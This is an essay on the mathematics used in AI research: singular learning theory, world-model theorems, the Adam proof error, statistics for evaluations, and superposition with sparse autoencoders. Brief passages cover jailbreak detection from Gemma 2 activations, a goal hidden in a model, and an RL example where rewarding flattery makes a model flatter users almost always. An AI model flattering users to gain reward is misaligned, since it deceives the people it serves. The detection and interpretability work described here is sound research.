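The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we require a lower loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter *w* between −1 and 1, and its loss is *w*². The loss is below ε when *w* is within √ε of zero, so the share of settings with loss below ε is ε to the power 1/2, and the exponent λ is 1/2. With two parameters and a loss of *a*² + *b*², those settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. In general, a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl in *d* parameters gives λ = *d*/2.

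The loss *a*²*b*² also has two parameters, but it is zero whenever either is zero. Its good settings form a cross along the two axes and take up a fraction √ε (1 + log(1/√ε)) of the square. The exponent of ε is again 1/2, so by this measure the model is about as complex as one with a single parameter.

| Loss | λ | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
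| *w*² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| *a*² + *b*² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| *a*²*b*² | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner. It starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings, the prior, and updates it on *n* data points to obtain the posterior. Its free energy *F*ₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole data set:

*F*ₙ = *nL*ₙ(*w*₀) + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows

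*L*ₙ(*w*₀) is the average loss at the best setting. The multiplicity *m* is 2 for *a*²*b*², which accounts for the extra logarithm there, and 1 for the other two losses.

We can apply the formula separately to two regions of parameter space, and the region with the lower free energy gets more of the posterior probability. Suppose region B has a loss 0.001 lower than region A, but its λ is higher by 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy once 0.001*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, which happens at about 117,000 data points. With less data, A gets more of the posterior probability, even though it is slightly less accurate, because it is simpler.

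The assumptions include independent data from a fixed source, a sufficiently regular loss, and a prior that doesn't exclude the best parameter settings. The formula also describes the limit where the number of data points, *n*, grows while the network stays the same size. It gives no numerical bound on the remainder, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether *n* is large enough for a large language model.

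### From the posterior to gradient descent

The most important assumption is that the learner is Bayesian. Gradient descent instead follows a path from one starting point, and its result can disagree with the Bayesian posterior even when the loss is just *a*²*b*². With very small steps, gradient descent keeps *a*² − *b*² constant, so if it starts at (0.5, 0.1), it ends near (0.49, 0). Given enough data, the posterior is about ten times as dense around *a* = 0.049 as around *a* = 0.49, because the valley of low loss is wider near (0, 0), where it crosses the other valley. Gradient descent does not weight points by this width. In real training, noise from random batches can push the weights along a valley, so the size of the difference is an empirical question.

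Some evidence suggests that the difference between stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian learning can be small. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, compared how often stochastic gradient descent reached particular functions with the probabilities a Bayesian learner would give them, and found a close correlation on several small classification tasks. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the two kinds of learning separately and found that the same special arrangements of weights mattered for both.

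Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, nevertheless argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A learner that prefers settings with a low λ will do well on new data only if the functions those settings compute resemble the truth, which depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions. The algebra of *a*²*b*² would be the same whether the settings on the cross computed a sensible rule or a strange one. With unlimited data, the Bayesian learner would reject a wrong rule anyway, but networks have to generalize from limited data.

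This seems right as a criticism of the claim that Watanabe's formula alone explains generalization. One response is to study the missing link, as Murfet and Troiani do in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which relates the structure of a computer program to the geometry around it in a space of programs. Even if gradient descent isn't Bayesian, λ may still be a useful measurement because it describes the shape of the loss.

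Researchers estimate a local version of λ by sampling weights near those of a trained model. The sampling density is proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*ₙ), with β = 1/log *n*, which favours weights with low loss, and an added penalty keeps the samples near the trained weights. The estimate is *n*β times the average increase in loss over the trained model's. For the loss *w*², the average increase is 1/(2*n*β) if we ignore the penalty, so the method correctly gives 1/2.

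Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate in a small transformer language model in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They divided training into stages, which coincided with the model learning common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then forming induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads and followed the heads as they took on different roles. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues have since studied larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), and found that estimates for models in the Pythia family were closely correlated with how far they could compress the models.

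These results show that the coefficient tracks real changes in a model, but not that training follows the free-energy formula, since other measures of complexity might also change when a model acquires a new mechanism. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, warn that the usual convergence guarantees for the sampling algorithms used to estimate the coefficient rely on assumptions that networks probably violate, so they tested the samplers on networks for which they could calculate the correct value. Those tests matter more than Watanabe's proof to someone who wants to use the coefficient.

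### Does a robust agent contain a model of the world?

A causal model describes which variables tend to go together and what would happen if someone changed one of them. A thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without a causal model, but if we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as in one of Levine's examples, it will keep cooling a cold room. An agent that continued to succeed after many such changes would have to adjust its behavior to what each mechanism does.

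Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this precise. An agent makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. Experimenters change the environment, sometimes hiding information, and tell the agent about each change. The agent's regret is how much less utility its policy gets than the best policy. If its regret is zero under every change in a large family, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

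The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. In a simple case, a doctor agent chooses between treatments A and B. A always cures patients of type 0 and never cures type 1. B cures type 1 with an unknown probability *q* and never cures type 0. The experimenters set the proportion of type 1 patients to α and gradually raise it. A cures 1 − α of the patients and B cures *q*α, so an optimal agent switches treatments when these cure rates are equal. If it switches at α = 0.6, then *q* is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The general proof repeats this with many pairs of interventions.

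In the same example, the conclusion weakens quickly if we allow the agent a regret of 0.05, meaning that its cure rate can be up to five percentage points below the best. It could then switch anywhere between 0.57 and 0.63, and we would infer a *q* between 0.59 and 0.75. Such an agent might perform well enough to satisfy a company, but we could infer only a rough model from its choices.

The theorem holds for almost all environments of the right kind. The exceptions involve exact ties or cancellations, as when two treatments are equally good for every patient, so the choice between them reveals nothing. It is more restrictive to assume, as the theorem does, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables its utility depends on, which excludes most tasks with several steps, and that the agent does well under the whole family of changes. If a language model handles the changes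 its developers tested but fails on others, they can't use the theorem to recover its causal model.

A follow-up by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers tasks with several steps. If an agent can pursue goals that chain *n* sub-goals together, an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy with an error proportional to 1/√*n*. Halving the error therefore takes chains four times as long.

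The theorem shows that such an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. As Levine points out, the theorem doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. An engineer could build a doctor agent from a table that lists the best treatment for each value of α. The procedure would recover *q* from the table, although no entry stores *q*. To find out whether a network represents *q*, researchers would have to intervene on its activations.

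The assumption of a known utility function is another obstacle to applying the theory to trained models. Levine notes that an agent's behaviour can't determine both its goal and its world model without more assumptions, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Developers know the reward they used in training, but the agent may have learned a different goal.

### The error in the proof for Adam

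Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Kingma and Ba introduced the optimizer Adam in 2014 with a proof that, on convex problems, its average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. Adam became one of the most widely used algorithms in machine learning. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that the proof contained an error and that the claim was false.

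Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. Each term in one of the proof's sums is a squared distance multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the step size. To bound the sum from above, the proof replaces each squared distance with its largest possible value, which works only if the change isn't negative. For example, if the change is −2 and the squared distance is 1, the term is −2. Replacing the squared distance with a maximum of 4 gives −8, which is less than −2 and so isn't an upper bound. The change is negative whenever Adam's effective step size grows, which can happen as a large gradient fades from the running average.

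In a simple version of their counterexample, *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through 3*x*, −*x* and −*x*. These add up to *x*, so the best choice is *x* = −1. Over one cycle, ordinary gradient descent moves by −3, +1 and +1 times the step size, a total of −1, which is in the right direction. Suppose Adam uses no momentum and gives the newest squared gradient a weight of 0.9 in the running average. Once the average settles into its cycle, Adam divides the three gradients by about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04. It then moves by about −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the step size, a total of +0.68, so it heads for *x* = 1, the worst possible choice.

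In practice, people give the newest gradient a far smaller weight, often 0.001. Reddi, Kale and Kumar proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, some convex problem still makes Adam fail. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (2022) that this proof depends on choosing the problem after the settings. If we fix the problem first and then give the running average a long enough memory, Adam does approach a solution under their assumptions.

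Reddi, Kale and Kumar also proposed a corrected algorithm, AMSGrad, which prevents the running average it divides by from decreasing. Most people kept using Adam, which they had adopted because it trained neural networks well. The original theorem didn't cover those networks, because their losses are non-convex.

### Proof skill and knowledge of training

Someone who had never trained a network could have found the error in the Adam proof by asking why a step was valid. AI systems that check proofs may now find such errors too. Such a reader could also notice that the power-seeking theorem counts rearrangements, that Watanabe's formula is about a posterior, and that Richens and Everitt recover a model from behaviour but don't locate it inside the agent. Noticing this takes patience with definitions more than expertise in Markov decision processes or algebraic geometry.

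Judging how much each gap matters took a different kind of knowledge. Turner could prove the power-seeking theorem, and the paper listed its main limitations, but he spent years working from a view of reward that he later rejected. A commenter had told him early on that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, and that the goals an agent learns can differ greatly from its reward function. Turner disagreed, and later called this a serious error. The commenter's objection came from thinking about how gradient descent shapes a network, and rechecking the proof would not have produced it.

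Even knowing how models are trained isn't enough to tell whether singular learning theory applies to a particular transformer. A mathematician can identify where an argument moves from the posterior to gradient descent, and an experienced engineer can explain why the two might differ. But someone has to measure how much they differ in that transformer.

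## Which mathematics helps in judging experimental results?

A measured difference means little until the researcher knows how large a difference chance alone would produce. This requires probability and statistics. One machine-learning researcher reported using these much more than linear algebra, 90% of which they almost never used. Most of the formulas are short, and mistakes usually come from the assumptions behind them.

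### Two models on the same 500 tasks

Suppose model A fails 10% of 500 tasks and model B fails 13% of the same tasks. Model A may be more reliable, or the chosen tasks may have favoured it by chance.

Score each task 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If a model fails with probability *p*, the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for A and 0.1131 for B. The variance of the difference is

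Var(*B* − *A*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail the same tasks. Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap.

If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the covariance is zero and the standard error is √(0.2031/500), or 0.0202. The gap of 0.03 is then about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally reliable models would show a gap at least that large about 14% of the time.

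But a task that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other. If their scores correlate at 0.7, the covariance is 0.7 × √(0.09 × 0.1131), or 0.0706. The variance of the difference falls to 0.0619 and the standard error to 0.0111, so the same gap is about 2.7 standard errors. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, well below the conventional threshold of 5%, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors.

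Counting tasks shows where the extra precision comes from.

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 7 | 42 |
| Only A fails | 43 | 8 |
| Only B fails | 58 | 23 |
| Neither fails | 392 | 427 |

Only the tasks on which the models differ are evidence of which is better. The right-hand column has 31 of these, and B fails 23 of them. If the models were equally reliable, B would have an even chance of failing each one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.1% of the time.

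For language models, this discussion largely began with Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller complained that researchers running evaluations had mostly ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. He recommends comparing models task by task whenever they have attempted the same tasks, since this requires no extra data.

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic for two unrelated models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many evaluations, the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score. For models with similar failure rates, this implies a correlation near 0.5. The gap in the example would then be 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold. Scores from two versions of the same model may well be more strongly correlated.

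The same variance determines how many tasks an experiment needs. By Miller's formula, detecting a true gap of 3 points between two models 80% of the time takes about 540 tasks if both models are scored on the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.7. It takes about 1,770 tasks per model if the samples are independent.

### What counts as an independent observation?

Dividing by *n* is only correct if the tasks are independent. MGSM, one benchmark that Miller discusses, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. If a model always got a problem right in every language or in none, there would be only 250 separate observations, and the standard error would be √10 (about 3.2) times as large as the simple formula gives. For Anthropic's models, Miller found it was 1.9 times as large. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of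 text, it was three times as large. Tripling the standard error would reduce the 2.7 in the example to 0.9.

Running each task several times raises a similar problem. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the variance of a score has two parts: the variance between tasks in how likely the model is to succeed, and the average variance within a task. In one of Miller's examples, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the parts 1/12 and 1/6. Averaging *K* answers per task gives

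variance per task = 1/12 + 1/(6*K*).

Sampling four answers per task instead of one halves the variance, from 1/4 to 1/8. More answers per task can't reduce it below 1/12, because that much of it comes from the choice of tasks. Treating four answers to each of 500 tasks as 2,000 independent observations would give a standard error about 30% too small.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero removes the variation within tasks but can increase the variation between them. In a true-or-false version of the example, a model with a 60% chance of success on a question then always succeeds, and one with a 40% chance always fails. The variance between tasks triples to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

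Wang found that when comparing two models, most of the variation usually comes from differences between runs on the same question, so repeating runs is often worthwhile. But he criticizes papers that calculate their error bars only from repeated runs on the same questions, because those error bars leave out the variation due to which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

Comparing many models makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% limit by 15. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.9, so the gap of 2.7 in the example is no longer significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such corrections, re-analyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.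 Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired and clustered formulas to any number of models.

### No failures in 300 runs

Safety researchers often look for rare failures and find none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

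The runs must also resemble the situations the researcher cares about. If the 300 runs used ten rewordings of each of 30 prompts, and the model responded the same way to all ten, the limit would be nearer 10%.

The usual formula for an error bar doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and so is the standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The theorem describes a limit, and doesn't specify how many scores are enough for the approximation to be good.

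In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, CLT intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller evaluations. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If a model has no failures in 20 tasks, both give an upper limit of about 16% for its failure rate, while the CLT formula gives zero.

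The simulations are weaker evidence for the Bayesian interval than they seem, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. A 95% Bayesian interval must then contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The Wilson interval also did well without making this assumption, which is more persuasive. In simulations with other distributions of accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

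Better methods are now easy to find, though many researchers don't use them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends explicit statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, an effect reported as 2.7 standard errors is really about 1.4.

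### When is a cosine of 0.15 surprising?

Interpretability researchers often compare directions by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose a model has 768-dimensional activations, and its steering vectors for flattery and deception have a cosine similarity of 0.15. This might suggest that the model represents flattery as a kind of deception.

To find out what chance would produce, we can hold one vector fixed and draw the other uniformly from all directions. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed vector is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The 768 squared coordinates of that vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/768. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√768, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.15 is more than four standard deviations from zero, which would happen about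 once in 30,000 draws.

This calculation is correct for a direction drawn uniformly at random, but directions that come from a model's activations are not uniformly distributed. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that the activations of many transformers point in similar directions even for unrelated inputs. In every layer of every speech model they tested, the average cosine between two activations was at least 0.2. A component shared by all activations is enough to cause this similarity. If it accounts for 15% of their squared length and the rest is random, two unrelated activations typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

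Subtracting the average activation removes the shared component, as does taking a difference of means to make a steering vector. But the activations may still vary much more along some directions than others. The typical chance cosine then depends on the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. With 768 dimensions, the effective dimension is 768 if all the variances are equal. If ten directions have 100 times the variance of the others, it is about 31, and the typical chance cosine is close to 0.18. A lemma in a quantum-computing paper, *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), also justifies replacing the dimension with the effective dimension.

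Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, a study of why search models favour AI-written text. They subtracted the vector for each human-written passage from the vector for an AI-written counterpart and compared the directions of the differences, using three standard deviations (0.108) as a threshold. Because real vectors are not evenly spread, as they acknowledged, they added a second test that reverses a random selection of the differences. This keeps the uneven geometry but removes any consistent direction from human to AI text. Their findings held up under this test too.

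*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering vector, meant to make the model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, with 320 random directions of each of three kinds.

| How they drew the directions | Standard deviation of the cosine with the steering vector | Directions with a larger average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.014 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the eight directions of greatest variation | 0.34 | 0 of 320 |
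| From the original data, with random reversals | 0.58 | 4 of 320 |

The steering vector was an average of 128 differences between paired activations. If all 128 had pointed the same way, reversing some of them would have shortened the average but left it on the same line, with a cosine of 1 or −1. Something similar happened in practice, as all four directions that outperformed the steering vector had cosines above 0.8 with it and so were partly copies of it. At the strict 1% level that Luo and colleagues had chosen in advance, the vector passed the comparison with uniform directions but failed the one with reversals.

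The reversal test's validity depends on whether the labels within each pair would be interchangeable if the concept made no difference. But the test can't easily distinguish the vector from closely related vectors, so a researcher has to decide which alternative explanation the baseline should rule out. For the flattery and deception vectors, a better baseline than 0.036 would be the cosines between steering vectors for many pairs of unrelated concepts, with all the vectors built the same way from the same model.

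### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If *P* gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and *Q* gives each 0.5, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is 0.37 but KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is 0.51.

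Luo and colleagues used KL divergence to compare steering vectors fairly. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers scaled each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.1. Unlike length, KL divergence depends only on the model's outputs, so a change of basis inside the network doesn't affect it.

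Developers also use KL divergence as a penalty when they train a model with reinforcement learning. Training maximizes the model's average reward minus β times KL(new model ‖ original model), which discourages large changes from the original behaviour when the reward is flawed. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model flatters the user 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for honesty. The best policy flatters 7% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1.

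A small KL divergence does not guarantee that a model is still safe, because the divergence depends on how the probabilities of answers change, not on which answers are harmful. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, and the new one gives it once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.08. If the new model instead just stopped using one of two equally common phrasings, the divergence would be 0.69.

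### Does a pure mathematics degree teach this?

A first course in probability usually covers the variance of a difference and the central limit theorem. Paired comparisons, clustered standard errors and corrections for multiple tests belong to statistics, which pure mathematics students can often avoid. KL divergence usually comes up in information theory or statistics, and the geometry of high-dimensional random vectors is often left to graduate courses. A graduate in economics or psychology may have had more practice with much of this material than a mathematics graduate. Miller took clustered standard errors from the social sciences, and every method in *evalci* is decades old.

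A mathematician can learn the formulas quickly but, as with theorems about trained models, still has to measure whether their assumptions hold.

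## Do elegant toy problems lead to findings about real models?

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is a good test of the complaint that mathematicians prefer elegant toy problems to real models. In 2022 researchers reduced it to a problem small enough to solve partly by hand. Within two years this work had led to a method that companies applied to their large language models. Other researchers, and some of the method's developers, then compared it with simpler methods, and many of the results were disappointing.

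### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If a model can use more features than it has neurons, it may store them along overlapping directions.

Their toy network takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it to *d* numbers with a matrix *W*, and tries to recover the list:

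*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The researchers chose the features themselves, so they could see exactly what the network did with each one.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing the *d* most important features at right angles and ignoring the rest. The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why the ReLU changes this. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* is then read as feature 1 and a negative *h* as feature 2. The readings are exact unless both features are active, when each is wrong by the smaller of the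 two values.

Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*. Ignoring one of them and always guessing its average gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of *p*²/3, because errors occur only when both features are active. Sharing gives the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7, and at *p* = 0.05 its loss is about 19 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly from ignoring a feature to sharing the dimension as the features become rarer.

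With five rare features and two dimensions, the network arranges the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart, with cosines of 0.31 and −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and there is no bias, the readings are:

| Features with value 1 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
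| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Levine uses the second row to illustrate interference, where feature 1 should read 1 but reads 1.31 because feature 2 adds 0.31. The errors in the first row are easier to fix. A bias of −0.45 removes the false readings of 0.31, and stretching the directions to length 1.2 brings the correct reading back to 1. Trained networks use milder versions of both adjustments.

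No adjustment can fix the third row. In a regular pentagon, the directions for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for feature 2, so the network stores "1 and 3" and "a moderate amount of 2" as the same two numbers. This works only because features are rarely active together. Two or more are active on 2.3% of inputs if each feature is active 5% of the time, but on 81% if each is active half the time.

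Larger toy networks produced more shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, each in its own small subspace. Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, a classical puzzle about how electrons spread out on a sphere. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seems "too elegant to be true", and thought there was a good chance that it was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

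### The theorem and its catch

Compressed sensing, which predates this work, is a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements of it. This is often possible if most of the numbers are zero, but not in general.

Suppose at most *s* of the *n* features are active at once. The theorem that Levine quotes requires *W* to change the squared length of every list with at most 2*s* nonzero entries by a fraction less than 1/√2. The true list *x* then has a smaller sum of absolute values than any other list *z* with *Wz* = *Wx*. A computer can find *x* efficiently by minimizing that sum.

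The condition uses 2*s* because two different lists with *s* active features each can differ in up to 2*s* places. If both gave the same activation, *W* would turn their difference into zero, which would violate the condition. The pentagon violates the condition for *s* = 2 because it turns the list (1, −0.62, 1, 0, 0) into zero.

A random *W*, suitably scaled, almost certainly meets the condition once *d* is larger than some constant times *s* log(*n*/*s*). If there are a million features and 50 are active at once, *s* log(*n*/*s*) is about 500. Large language models have a few thousand dimensions, which could therefore be enough, depending on the constant.

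However, a network's next layer reads a feature by multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function, not by solving an optimization problem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the method of reading matters a great deal. To read back every combination of active features with a single matrix, a layer needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. For 50 active features, the square is 2,500.

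The bigger problem for interpretability is that the theorem assumes we know *W*. Researchers can record a trained language model's activations, but they don't know its feature directions. They have to infer both the directions and the values from the activations alone, which is called dictionary learning. Levine explains that theorems exist for this too, showing that the activations determine the directions up to their order and scale if the lists are exactly sparse and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The second assumption fails for real features because they tend to occur together.

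### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder attempts dictionary learning on a real model without waiting for a theorem that covers it. It is a small network that turns an activation *a* into a long list *z* of non-negative numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activation as *Dz*, apart from a constant. The columns of *D*, which usually have length 1, are the candidate feature directions. In the basic version, training minimizes

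‖*a* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, an L1 penalty, rewards using few latents. Even in the simplest case, where the activation is exactly one dictionary direction, the penalty lowers the best value of its latent from 1 to 1 − λ/2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to reduce the biases that the penalty introduces.

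Another distortion is harder to remove. Suppose a model stores "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and text about dogs activates both. A dictionary with these two directions represents dogs with two latents, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with "animal" and the diagonal between the two directions uses only the diagonal latent, with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the model's activation perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. In that second dictionary, the "animal" latent doesn't activate on text about dogs, which researchers call feature absorption. It occurs here because "dog" never appears without "animal", which violates the assumptions that theorems on dictionary learning make about how features vary.

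Researchers nevertheless learned a great deal about large models from sparse autoencoders. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. Other teams used sparse autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and to extract a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The toy model contributed to this work by giving people a reason to look for more directions than there are neurons. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

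### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's latents. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, reported an indirect test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, the autoencoders should help with some practical task.

The team tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's safety training. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking for a dangerous instruction to be repeated in capital letters.

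They predicted that a classifier using only a few latents would transfer better to unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every direction and so might pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe transferred better. On unfamiliar prompts, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability above 0.999, and the best single latent did much worse. Combinations of latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

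Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information the probes needed.

The latents did help the team find flaws in their data. One of the best latents at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only their harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws, which probably also improved the linear probe's performance on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

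Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison across 113 classification datasets. They chose four difficult conditions in which they expected interpretable latents to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and data that change between training and testing. Adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods, and using validation data to pick among them all, did not consistently improve performance.

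*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers reached this result. They repeatedly found an apparent advantage for sparse autoencoders, looked harder for a simple alternative, and saw the advantage disappear. This happened even when the task was finding flaws in datasets, because an ordinary probe also revealed the flaws when they looked at the texts it scored most highly.

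### Autoencoders on random networks

Latents may still be real features even if they are poor classifiers. The usual evidence is that people or other language models can describe what a latent responds to and use the description to predict when it will be active. In 2025, Heap and colleagues ran this test on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The latents got interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained models.

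A random network still gives different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to one word, and such a latent is easy to describe. A high average score therefore isn't evidence that the model learned the features, just as a cosine of 0.15 isn't evidence of a relationship until we know what unrelated vectors would give. The result doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless.

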